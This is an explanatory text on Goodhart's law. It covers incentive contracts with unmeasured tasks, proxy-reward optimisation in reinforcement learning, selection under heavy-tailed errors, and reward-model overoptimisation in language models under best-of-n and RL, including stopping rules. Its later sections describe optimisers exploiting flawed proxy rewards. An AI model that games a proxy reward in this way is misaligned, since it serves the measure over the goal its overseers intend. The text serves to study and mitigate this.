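| 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.67, −0.33) | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | (0.53, −0.47) | 5% |

The exam and the school's values are the same in every row. The best bonus is 1 − c and the fraction is (1 − c)/2. Both fall as the two tasks compete more, so a measure that omits one task becomes less useful.

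Budde works through the mirror image of the top row, f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1), and finds that the fraction rises from ½ to ¾ when the tasks help each other. One factor in his printed formula has K where it should have K⁻¹, but his answer of ¾ is right. He describes the fraction as the squared cosine of the angle between the ideal effort and the effort the agent chooses. This is true only if the angle is measured with the inner product defined by K. The two efforts point along (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the squared cosine of the ordinary angle between them is 0.9.

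### When the best bonus is zero

Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper contains a formula for two tasks, only one of which the principal can measure. Without risk, and with the cost function used in the table, it reduces to

b* = f₁ − cf₂,

which agrees with the table. The best bonus can even be negative. If the school values reasoning three times as much as basic skills and c is 0.5, then b* is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the school would do best to penalise high scores, even though it values basic skills. But if the teacher can lower the scores at no cost to herself, a penalty only encourages her to do so. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that zero can then be the best rate, even when the measure is perfectly reliable.

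Holmstrom and Milgrom's best-known result is about a homeowner who hires a contractor for remodelling. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. They prove that, under their assumptions, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus for finishing on time, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

In the model, a contractor's pay depends linearly on a measure of one part of his job, and his cost depends only on his total attention, however he divides it. He is willing to work up to some total, t̄, without a bonus. Both parts of the job are valuable, but the job is worth nothing if he gives no attention to the unmeasured part.

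The best bonus rate for timeliness is zero. On a fixed wage, the contractor works t̄ hours and doesn't mind how he divides them, so he can follow the homeowner's wishes. With even a tiny bonus for timeliness, an hour spent on finishing early pays more than an hour spent on anything else and is no more tiring, so he gives the unmeasured part no attention and the job is worth nothing. With a penalty for timeliness, he neglects the schedule and works less than t̄ hours in total. The homeowner could do better by paying a fixed wage and asking him to spend all t̄ hours on the unmeasured part.

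The sudden collapse comes from assuming that the two kinds of attention are perfect substitutes. In the table, the best bonus falls gradually and reaches zero only as c approaches 1. In a footnote to a related result about employees, Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that the best rate isn't necessarily zero with a general quadratic cost. The result also depends on the contractor's willingness to work without a bonus, because a fixed wage would achieve nothing with a contractor who did only what the bonus paid for.

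Holmstrom and Milgrom use the result to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward timely completion, while commercial construction contracts often do. They argue that commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality more easily. The pattern is also consistent with another explanation they mention, that homeowners often change the design partway through, which would make a deadline clause unenforceable.

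They see a similar contrast in fast food. Franchisees pay royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales and keep the rest, while managers of company-owned stores typically get no explicit bonus. A franchisee also owns the store's long-term value, and so has much more reason to look after the store than a manager on a large sales bonus would.

A task that the measure omits can also get effort because the agent cares about it. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau, 2026) shows that a firm does best to hire managers biased towards whatever it measures poorly, because it can then offer strong bonuses for the rest. Chaigneau suggests that this is why some companies committed to environmental and social goals hire chief executives who care about those goals, but base little of the executives' pay on them. In the 45-degree example, a teacher who always puts one unit of effort into reasoning because she cares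 about it would respond to b = 1 by choosing (1, 1), the ideal. The cos²θ limit therefore applies to what the bonus can achieve by itself.

### Distortion and risk

Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that paying an agent for something other than the principal's objective generally falls short of the ideal, even when the agent doesn't mind risk. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by its distortion and its risk. Distortion is the misalignment between f and g, which the angle θ measures. Risk comes from influences on the score that the agent can't control, such as an unusually hard exam.

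Risk matters because a risk-averse agent wants compensation for uncertain pay. If σ² is the variance of the noise in the score and r is the agent's aversion to risk, the compensation is ½rb²σ². With the original cost ½|a|², the best bonus becomes

b* = f·g / (|g|² + rσ²),

a formula that Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, also derive. Budde shows that the fraction of the maximum surplus is then the product of two factors:

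cos²θ × 1 / (1 + rσ²/|g|²).

A noiseless exam at 45 degrees achieves ½ × 1 = ½. An exam that weights both skills correctly, g = (1, 1), but is noisy enough that rσ² = 2, achieves 1 × ½ = ½. The school should be indifferent between them, but they have to be improved in different ways. Adding more questions of the same kind can average out noise but doesn't change the angle.

A high correlation between the measure and the value doesn't guarantee a small angle between them. Gibbons, who credits Baker with clearing up this confusion, gives the example of a division's accounting earnings and its firm's stock price. The business cycle moves both, so they may be highly correlated. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, and a manager whose bonus depends on earnings may neglect the long run.

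The separation into distortion and risk also depends on the cost of effort. *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics and the Trade-Off* (Schnedler, 2006) compares measures with the same signal-to-noise ratio, |g|²/σ². The best of these measures points in the same direction as the benefit if all tasks are equally costly and don't interact, but it may be almost perpendicular to the benefit if the costs differ. In Budde's example with two tasks that help each other, a distorted measure draws out more effort relative to its noise than a perfectly aligned one with the same signal-to-noise ratio, because it rewards both tasks. This advantage outweighs the distortion once the agent's risk aversion, r, exceeds 2.

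Baker's distinction helps explain why a school might test its students but not pay teachers for the results. The scores can be informative as long as teachers have no reason to teach to the test. Kaarbøe and Olsen, who discuss this example, add that removing the bonus may not remove the incentive. High scores can still lead to a later pay rise by making a teacher look talented, or influence which classes she gets.

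## When does more optimisation start to lower the goal?

A school that wants higher exam scores can reward its teachers for them or hire applicants whose past classes scored well. Rewards can change how teachers teach, whereas hiring only selects from the teachers who have applied. Either larger rewards or more selective hiring can eventually lower the true goal, but for different reasons.

### Policies as visit frequencies

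Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that change their behaviour step by step to earn more proxy reward. Such an agent moves among a finite number of states, and its policy determines how likely it is to take each action in each state. For a state s and an action a, the visit frequency is

η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(the agent is in s and takes a at time t),

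where γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The full list η, with one entry for every pair of state and action, is the policy's occupancy measure. If R(s, a) is the reward for taking a in s, the expected total reward is the sum of η(s, a)R(s, a) over all pairs, or η·R. A policy can affect its reward in complicated ways, but the reward is always a linear function of the visit frequencies.

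The attainable lists of frequencies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, such as a triangle or a cube. Its corners come from policies that always take the same action in a given state. Karwowski and colleagues remove the part of each reward that no policy can affect, then measure the angle between what remains of the proxy and what remains of the true reward. The angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

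For example, a student repeatedly chooses whether to spend an hour working on past papers, studying the subject or looking at her phone. There is one state and there are three actions. If we measure the frequency of each action as a share of her time, the frequencies add up to 1, so the possible combinations form a triangle. An hour of each action gives her 5, 4 and 0 respectively in exam marks (the proxy), and 4, 5 and 0 in education (the goal). Subtracting the average, 3, from every number in each list leaves (2, 1, −3) and (1, 2, −3). This lowers the reward of every policy by 3, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The cosine of the angle between the two new lists is 13/14, so the angle is 21.8 degrees.

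Suppose the student starts with equal shares and follows the path of steepest ascent, which always moves in the attainable direction that raises the proxy fastest per unit of distance. At first this direction is (2, 1, −3), so she spends less time on her phone and more on both kinds of work until her phone time reaches zero. After that, she can earn more marks only by replacing study with past papers.

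| Shares of time (papers, subject, phone) | Exam marks per hour | Education per hour |
|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 3 | 3 |
| (5/9, 4/9, 0) | 4.56 | 4.44 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 5 | 4 |

Education starts to fall at the boundary because her path changes direction there. Until then, she moves at right angles to the kernel. The boundary blocks that direction, so every further gain in marks also requires a move in the kernel. The move from study to past papers, (1, −1, 0), is the sum of (2, 1, −3)/14 and 3(4, −5, 1)/14. The first part adds 0.93 to education. The second part is in the kernel, so it leaves the marks unchanged, but it lowers education by 1.93. Overall, education falls by 1.

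The same holds in larger environments. Inside the polytope, steepest ascent on the proxy raises the true reward whenever the angle between the proxy and true rewards is less than 90 degrees. At a boundary, the true reward can start to fall only if that angle is larger than the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to the boundary, which is 10.9 degrees in the example. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy's rate of increase per unit of distance never goes up along the path. The path therefore turns further from the proxy's direction as it meets more boundaries, and the true reward becomes more likely to fall.

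This resembles Wentworth's point that conflicts begin at the Pareto frontier, although reaching a boundary doesn't always lower the goal. For example, if past papers contributed 5 to education and study contributed 3, education would rise all the way to (1, 0, 0).

### How often the true reward falls

Karwowski and colleagues looked for such falls in small simulated environments. Some were grids, including one with a cliff that the agent could slip off. Others were trees of branching choices, or had up to 512 states with random rules for moving between them. In each one, they drew two random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and made a series of proxies by mixing in more and more of the other. They increased the optimisation pressure either by gradually reducing a bonus for acting at random or by making the agent choose the actions with the highest long-run proxy reward more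 and more consistently.

The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments, which produced 30,400 data points. Falls were larger when the angle between the proxy and true rewards was larger, as the geometry predicts, and smaller when the agent gave less weight to future rewards. The number of states made no significant difference. The 19.3 per cent figure depends on how the researchers generated the rewards, which was at random. The rate could be higher or lower for rewards that people write for real tasks.

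### A rule for when to stop

If we know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, we can tell when the next step becomes risky. Karwowski and colleagues stop at the first policy πᵢ for which

(J(πᵢ₊₁) − J(πᵢ)) / |ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ| < |R| sin θ,

where J is the expected proxy reward and R is the proxy after they remove the part that no policy can affect. The left side is the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance. (Their pseudocode prints the inequality the wrong way round.)

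The rule follows from adding two angles. Let φ be the angle between the proxy and the next step, so that the left side equals |R| cos φ. The true reward is at most θ away from the proxy, and therefore at most φ + θ away from the step. The step can't lower the true reward if φ + θ is at most 90°, but if the sum is larger, the step would lower some reward within θ of the proxy. φ + θ > 90° is the same as cos φ < sin θ, which gives the inequality.

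In the student's case, the proxy (2, 1, −3) has length 3.74, and sin 21.8° is 0.37, so the threshold is 1.39. Moving from study to past papers earns 0.71 marks per unit of distance, which is below the threshold. With a bound of 21.8 degrees, she should therefore stop at (5/9, 4/9, 0), where education is highest on her path. If the angle were known to be below 10.9 degrees, she could safely continue.

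With the rule, true reward never fell in the same environments, but stopping early gave up a lot of it. The average loss was about 10 per cent in the random environments and 44 per cent on the cliff. The losses varied widely. In the random environments the median loss was only about 0.1 per cent, and in some runs the agent ended up with more true reward than full optimisation would have given it.

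The losses come from guarding against every true reward within θ of the proxy, even though only one of them is the actual goal. If exam marks were all that mattered, the student who stopped at (5/9, 4/9, 0) would get 4.56 instead of the 5 she could have had.

We can also search the whole polytope, rather than a single path, for the policy that does best under the worst possible true reward within an angle θ of the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues derive an objective for this, which is the component of the visit frequencies along the proxy minus tan θ times the length of the perpendicular component. The perpendicular component lies in the kernel, so the objective penalises movement that doesn't change the proxy. In the student's case, maximising this objective leads to the same stopping point.

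Both methods need a reliable bound on the angle. If the real angle is larger than θ, the agent can lose as much true reward as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, or from the learning method and the amount of data behind the proxy. Estimating the agent's visit frequencies can also take a lot of computation in a large environment.

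### Picking from a fixed population

Hiring the applicants with the best scores selects among them without moving anyone along a path. To see how this affects the goal, suppose the applicants' outcomes x follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The proxy is c·x and the goal is w·x. We want the average value of the goal among applicants whose proxy score is m.

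We can split the goal into a multiple of the score and a remainder:

w·x = b(c·x) + r, with b = wᵀΣc / cᵀΣc.

The covariance between r and the score is wᵀΣc − b(cᵀΣc), which is zero by the choice of b. For Gaussian variables, zero covariance means independence. Knowing the score therefore tells us nothing about r, whose average stays at zero, and

E[w·x | c·x = m] = m(wᵀΣc) / (cᵀΣc).

Setting one coordinate's weight in w to 1 and the others to 0 gives the average of that coordinate alone. As selection gets stricter, the average of an unmeasured coordinate rises if its correlation with the score is positive, falls if it is negative, and stays the same if it is zero. Unlike the robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, selection doesn't drive omitted features to their minimum values, because it doesn't change the applicants and so frees no resources.

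Suppose a university ranks applicants by exam skill x alone, but its goal is x + y, where y is understanding. Both x and y have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If their correlation is 0.5, applicants who score 2 on the exam have an average understanding of 1, and the goal averages 3. If the correlation is −0.5, perhaps because the applicants had similar amounts of study time and divided it differently, those who score 2 have an average understanding of −1. Selecting them lowers understanding but still raises the goal, which averages 1 among them and 0 among all applicants.

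With the goal x + 3y and a correlation of −0.5, the average goal at a score of 2 is 2 − 3 = −1, so selection lowers it. Even the mildest selection does this, because the average goal is a straight-line function of m. In a Gaussian population, the average goal therefore has no turning point, and more selection either keeps raising it, keeps lowering it or leaves it unchanged.

The same formula applies when we write the proxy as M = G + ξ, the goal plus a gap. If G and ξ have variances v and u and covariance k, the average goal at score m is m(v + k)/(v + u + 2k). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, by Majka and El-Mhamdi, gives this expression as an approximation for the average goal among all candidates above a high threshold m. They assume that the goal varies more than the gap, which guarantees that v + k is positive. Without that assumption, the average goal can fall as m rises.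 For example, it is −m/4 when v = 1, u = 4 and k = −1.5.

They also show that the correlation between M and G among the selected candidates shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises, even though the goal keeps improving. They call this a benign Goodhart's law. It happens because candidates above a very high threshold have almost the same score, and the small differences that remain are weak predictors of the goal.

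### Why heavy tails matter

Gaussian distributions have light tails, so extreme values are very rare. If the gap has heavier tails, a very high score may reflect the gap more than the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked this out for gaps independent of the goal. In several of their cases, the goal is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

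To score above m, a candidate whose goal value is 1 needs a gap above m − 1, while one whose goal value is 0 needs a gap above m. The table shows how many times more likely the first candidate is to score above m. The Gaussian gap has a standard deviation of 1, the exponential gap has a mean of 1, and the chance that the power-law gap exceeds x is x^−2.5 for x above 1.

| Threshold m | Gaussian gap | Exponential gap | Power-law gap |
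|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | about 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

With a Gaussian gap, the better candidate's advantage grows as selection gets stricter. With an exponential gap, the advantage stays the same, so the average goal stops rising, here at 0.58. With a power-law gap, the advantage disappears, because a candidate who needs a gap of 9 is hardly more likely to pass than one who needs 10. In this last case, the average goal is 0.64 among candidates who score above 2 and 0.52 among those who score above 10. As the threshold rises further, the average falls back towards 0.5, its value without selection.

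A high correlation between proxy and goal across the whole population offers little protection when the gap between them follows a power law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, with a correlation of ρ, selecting less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of candidates can be counterproductive. If ρ is 0.99, this fraction is 14 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

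If both the goal and the gap follow power laws, the outcome depends on which has the heavier tail. When the goal's tail is heavier, exceptionally high scores usually come from exceptionally good candidates, and M becomes a better guide as selection gets stricter. When the gap's tail is heavier, the goal eventually falls, but this can require extreme selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the goal starts to fall only when selection is strict enough to pick about one candidate in four million.

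In the bounded cases above, a gap that is independent of the goal can at worst make selection useless, but a gap that depends on the goal can make it harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the gap has the same mean and variance at every value of the goal, but a heavier tail where the goal is lower. The average goal then falls without limit as the threshold rises.

Majka and El-Mhamdi give another example, in which the goal can't go below zero and has an average of 1. A candidate whose goal value is g has a gap larger than x with probability exp(−g(xᵇ⁻¹ − 1)), for x above 1. Large gaps are therefore much more common among candidates with low goal values. Among candidates with a gap above x, the average goal is 1/xᵇ⁻¹. For gaps above 10, this is 0.01 if b = 3 and 0.0001 if b = 5. A larger b gives the gap a lighter tail but makes the average goal fall faster as x grows, so the rate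 of decline doesn't depend only on how heavy the tail is.

The two papers use "strong Goodhart" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use it whenever M and G become negatively correlated among the top candidates, including the power-law case where the goal returns to its average. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve it for cases where the goal approaches its lowest possible value. They call the outcome weak if the average goal stays below some level lower than its maximum, so the power-law case is weak by their definition.

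### Best-of-n selection

AI developers often use a simple selection method called best-of-n. A language model writes n answers to a question, and a reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, picks the one with the highest score. OpenAI explains how to calculate the optimisation pressure from this selection using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the selected answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made each answer.

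Rank all possible answers from 0 (worst score) to 1 (best), and assume there are no ties. An ordinary answer is equally likely to have any rank u, whereas the best of n has the probability density nuⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is therefore the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) over the selected answers. The average of log u is −1/n, so

KL = log n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the base distribution is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 nats for n = 60,000. Because it grows so slowly, best-of-n is a mild optimiser even with a lot of computing power.

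In a Gaussian population, the expected best score among n candidates grows roughly as √(2 log n). The average goal is a fixed multiple of the score, so it grows in proportion to √KL for large n. In the university example, if the correlation is 0.5, the best of 1,000 applicants has an expected exam skill of 3.24 and an expected understanding of 1.62.

A population with a few misleading candidates can behave differently. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model produces a good output (quality 0.9, score 0.62) with probability 0.49, a mediocre one (quality 0.6, score 0.48) with probability 0.49, and a bad one (quality 0.4, score 0.64) with probability 0.02. The correlation between score and quality is 0.88, so the score looks like a good proxy.

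With best-of-n in this example, we pick the bad output whenever it appears among the n samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. Otherwise, we pick the good output if it appears.

| n | Chance of picking the bad output | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.81 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.73 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

Mild selection mostly replaces mediocre outputs with good ones. Above n = 4, average quality falls because few mediocre outputs are left to avoid and the rare bad one turns up more often. From n = 19, selection gives a worse result than taking the first output.

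### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they let a large reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the humans. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and used these as proxies. With d = √KL, the following formulas fitted the score that the large model gave:

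best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gain is largest at d = α/(2β), where the slope α − 2βd is zero. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would come at a KL of 6.25, or n ≈ 1,400. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

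Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also reduced the harm. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so KL isn't a reliable way to compare the amount of optimisation between the two methods. Penalising the model for its KL divergence had much the same effect on the large model's score as stopping early.

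Gao and colleagues point out that independent Gaussian noise can't explain the fall. If the true reward is Gaussian too, its average must keep rising with the proxy, as in the selection formula above. The cause must be another kind of noise or a systematic error. They expected the main cause to be that optimisation leads to unusual answers, for which the proxy is inaccurate. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

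*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reward model's error has light tails, loosening a KL penalty can raise the true reward without limit. If the error has heavy tails, some policies get an arbitrarily high proxy reward while doing no better than the original model. The reward models measured in the paper seemed to have light-tailed errors. This makes heavy tails a less likely explanation for the curves that Gao and colleagues found, although the measurements come from different reward models.

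Best-of-n may be safer than a KL penalty when tails are moderately heavy. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) considers rewards whose tails shrink at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to constants, for some positive θ. The expected reward under best-of-n then grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ), which rules out the most severe failures. The result doesn't cover power-law tails, which shrink more slowly.

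### What later work added

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also describes methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward, and the formula fitted those judgements with about half the error of a quadratic curve.

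Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent Gaussian variables, and the optimiser knows about them only through D comparisons between pairs of answers. They prove that the attainable gain grows in proportion to

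√min(log D, K),

where K is the limit on the KL divergence. The K part follows from a property of Gaussian variables. Raising the mean of one with standard deviation σ by δ requires a KL divergence of at least δ²/(2σ²), so a limit of K allows an increase of at most σ√(2K). The log D part arises because an optimiser that knows about only a limited number of answers can't find one much better than the best of them. Once K exceeds roughly log D, further optimisation has no more information to work with.

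They tested the dependence on data using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human judges. The proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they found the highest true reward that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. As the number of comparisons, D, grew from 600 to 300,000, this peak followed √(log D) closely. This fitted much better than growth in proportion to D or √D. The evidence against log D is weaker, since log D fitted the smallest proxy almost as well as √(log D), and slightly better when the comparisons were noisy.

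If the rule holds, more data helps only slowly, because √(log D) rises by 40 per cent over that range. The theory also puts an upper limit on the gain, but it doesn't predict that further optimisation will lower the true reward. In the proof, the proxy is the best estimate that the comparisons allow, and optimising such a proxy harder never lowers the expected true reward. But a real reward model can be confidently wrong about answers unlike those in its training data, as with the rare bad output in the three-output example.

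Researchers have begun to adapt selection to this risk. *Whether or Where?* (2026) describes Best-of-Tails, a method that estimates how heavy the upper tail of the reward is and uses that estimate to set how cautiously it selects.

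## When is the kernel only an artifact of redundant coordinates?

To compare a proxy reward with a true reward, Karwowski and colleagues first had to remove the part of each that no policy can affect. Otherwise, the angle between the two would have depended partly on how the rewards were written. Any list of coordinates can cause the same problem. If a school duplicates a column in its records, the kernel of its proxy gains a dimension, even though nothing about its students has changed.

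### Two kinds of redundancy

Sometimes a constraint ties coordinates together, as when we record a room's temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. We can exclude the redundant direction this creates by considering only moves that satisfy the constraint.

Butter listed on two lines of a recipe is different, because no constraint stops the cook from moving a gram from one line to the other. To remove this redundancy, we have to merge the descriptions, for example by recording only the total amount of butter.

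A sound proxy gives an outcome the same score however the outcome is described. If a competition scored recipes by their number of lines, a cook could gain a point by listing the butter on two lines instead of one. This would be a spurious direction, because it changes the written recipe but not the dish.

### Counting the kernel's dimensions

After merging duplicate descriptions, we can count how much of the kernel is redundant, indifferent or substantive. Suppose each outcome x is a list of n numbers and the proxy is c·x, where c lists the weights. The matrix G has one row of weights for each goal coordinate, so changing the outcome by d changes the goals by Gd.

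We choose t independent feasible moves from which we can build all the others, and make them the columns of a matrix B. Every feasible move then has the form d = Bu, where u lists how much of each chosen move it uses. The move d changes the goals by GBu and the proxy by cᵀBu. We assume cᵀB is not zero, which means at least one feasible move changes the proxy.

The whole kernel has n − 1 dimensions. Feasible moves in the kernel satisfy cᵀBu = 0, a single equation in t unknowns, so t − 1 of these dimensions are feasible. The constraints rule out the other n − t, which are redundant.

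A feasible kernel move is indifferent if it also leaves every goal unchanged, so that GBu = 0. Put the row cᵀB underneath GB and let r be the rank of the combined matrix. Then u has to satisfy r independent equations, which leaves t − r indifferent dimensions. Subtracting these from the t − 1 feasible dimensions leaves r − 1 substantive ones. The three numbers add up to the whole kernel:

(r − 1) + (t − r) + (n − t) = n − 1.

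Adding an indifferent move to a substantive one gives another substantive move, so r − 1 counts substantive directions as different only if they differ by more than an indifferent move. Any duplicate descriptions we haven't merged are counted in t − r, because switching between descriptions of the same outcome changes neither the goals nor a sound proxy. For nonlinear goals and proxies, the same count works near a given outcome if we replace the weights with gradients.

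### A tutor's records

A tutor records four things about a student's week: drill hours a, the same drill time b in minutes, hours of explanation e, and the workbook's colour d, as a number on a colour chart. The constraint is b = 60a. The tutor has two goals, exam skill and lasting understanding. An hour of either activity adds one unit of exam skill, so exam skill is a + e. Only explanation adds lasting understanding, so understanding is e. The proxy is the mark, 2a + e, on a weekly test that repeats many of the drilled questions.

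The tutor can change the drill time, the explanation time and the colour separately, so

B has the columns (1, 60, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1).

In terms of these three moves, the goals have rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the proxy has row (2, 1, 0). The proxy's row is twice the first goal's row minus the second's, so the combined matrix has rank 2. With n = 4, t = 3 and r = 2, the kernel has one dimension of each kind.

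| Change in (a, b, e, d) | Change in mark | Change in (exam skill, understanding) | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | Redundant |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | Indifferent |
| (1, 60, −2, 0) | 0 | (−1, −2) | Substantive |

The last row represents one more hour of drill and two fewer hours of explanation. The mark stays the same, while exam skill falls by 1 and understanding by 2. For any positive weights p and q that the tutor gives to exam skill and understanding, the value falls by p + 2q.

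A proxy can rise with every activity and still put negative weight on one of the goals. Here the mark rises with the hours spent on each activity, but the goals are exam skill x and understanding y. Since a = x − y and e = y, the mark is 2(x − y) + y = 2x − y. The weight on understanding is negative because, at a given level of exam skill, more understanding means less drill.

The proxy's weights can also be misleading when coordinates repeat each other. The tutor could write the mark as a + b/60 + e without changing the mark for any real week. The redundant direction in the kernel would then be the impossible move (−1, 60, 0, 0) instead of a change in the minutes alone. The other two rows of the table would stay the same.

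A proxy can fail even when there are no substantive dimensions. Suppose the student always works ten hours a week, so that a + e = 10. This second constraint reduces t to 2 and r to 1, which leaves no substantive dimensions, one indifferent and two redundant. But replacing an hour of explanation with an hour of drill raises the mark by 1 and lowers understanding by 1. This move isn't in the kernel, because it changes the mark. When r is 1, each goal changes by a fixed multiple of the change in the mark, but the multiple can be negative. This case can't arise in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because a feature there can always fall without another one rising.

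### More goals and spurious components

Suppose k goals can vary independently, so that GB has rank k. Adding the proxy's row raises the rank by at most one, so r is either k or k + 1. The kernel therefore has at least k − 1 substantive dimensions. With two independent goals, there is always at least one such dimension, whichever formula the tutor picks for the mark.

The rank is k when the proxy's row is a weighted sum of the goals' rows, as it is for the tutor. Otherwise, the proxy's row is a weighted sum of the goals' rows plus a non-zero remainder perpendicular to all of them, called the proxy's spurious component. Moving along this component changes the proxy but none of the goals. The rank is then k + 1, which gives k substantive dimensions.

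The extra dimension appears because a spurious move can cancel a real move's effect on the mark. Suppose the tutor can also give hints during the test, each of which adds one mark and changes neither goal. The tutor can then drop an hour of explanation and give one hint, which leaves the mark unchanged and lowers both goals by 1. Dropping an hour of drill and giving two hints also leaves the mark unchanged, but lowers only exam skill. Hints therefore make any combination of changes to the two goals possible at the same mark, whereas without them every substantive move changes the goals in the ratio 1 to 2.

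If the tutor agrees on weights and treats the goal as one value, k is 1 and there is at most one substantive dimension. The number is zero only if the mark is a multiple of the value over all feasible moves. With equal weights, the value is (a + e) + e = a + 2e. The mark, 2a + e, isn't a multiple of that value, so it has both a substantive and a spurious direction. For example, two more hours of drill and one fewer hour of explanation raise the mark by 3 and leave the value unchanged.

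### Rewards that rank policies in the same way

Reward functions have a similar redundancy, which can make a good proxy look bad. In an environment with one state and two actions, a reward can be written as a pair of numbers, one for each action. The rewards (1, 0) and (11, 10) are 42 degrees apart. But an agent that takes the first action with probability p earns an average of p under the first reward and 10 + p under the second, so both rewards rank all policies the same way.

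The rewards (10, 11) and (11, 10) are only 5 degrees apart, but they rank all policies in opposite orders. Euclidean distance is also misleading, since it is 14.1 for the equivalent pair and 1.4 for this opposed pair.

The two probabilities add up to 1, so the only feasible move is to shift probability between the actions, in the direction (1, −1). Projecting a reward onto this direction subtracts the average of its two numbers from each. Both (1, 0) and (11, 10) become (½, −½), so the angle between them is now zero. The opposed rewards become (−½, ½) and (½, −½), which are 180 degrees apart.

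Karwowski and colleagues define their projection onto the span of all attainable visit frequencies. With one state and two actions, this span is the whole plane, so the projection would leave the angles at 42 and 5 degrees. Their proofs require a projection onto the span of the differences between policies' visit frequencies, which gives the right answer.

In an environment with several states, each state adds a constraint on the visit frequencies. The visits to a state s′ must equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals:

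Σₐ η(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ τ(s′ | s, a) η(s, a),

where μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′ and τ(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching it after taking action a in state s. If there are |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S||A| frequencies and |S| constraints, which leaves |S|(|A| − 1) feasible dimensions.

These constraints show which rewards are equivalent. Multiply the equation for each state s′ by any number Φ(s′), add up the equations and rearrange. The result is

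Σₛ,ₐ η(s, a) [γ E Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] = −Σₛ μ(s) Φ(s),

where E averages over the possible next states. The right side doesn't depend on the policy. Adding the expression in brackets to a reward therefore changes the total for every policy by the same amount.

Researchers call this potential shaping and call Φ the potential. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied it in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* because designers often add extra rewards to help an agent learn. For example, someone might reward a robot for each step towards a door. If steps back carry no penalty, the robot can collect the reward repeatedly by walking back and forth.

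Potential shaping prevents this. Let the potential be 3 where the robot stands and 4 one step closer to the door, with γ = 0.9. Stepping forward gives a reward of 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 0.6. Stepping back gives 0.9 × 3 − 4 = −1.3, which discounting reduces to −1.17. The round trip gives a total of −0.57, the same as standing still for two steps.

Ng and colleagues proved that potential shaping and positive scaling preserve the best policies, and that no other change is guaranteed to unless we know more about the environment. If we know how likely each next state is, we can also redistribute reward among the next states, as long as the average for each action stays the same. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 2 for reaching one and 0 for the other is equivalent to a reward of 1 for each. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) calls this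 S′-redistribution, and uses the result that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling.

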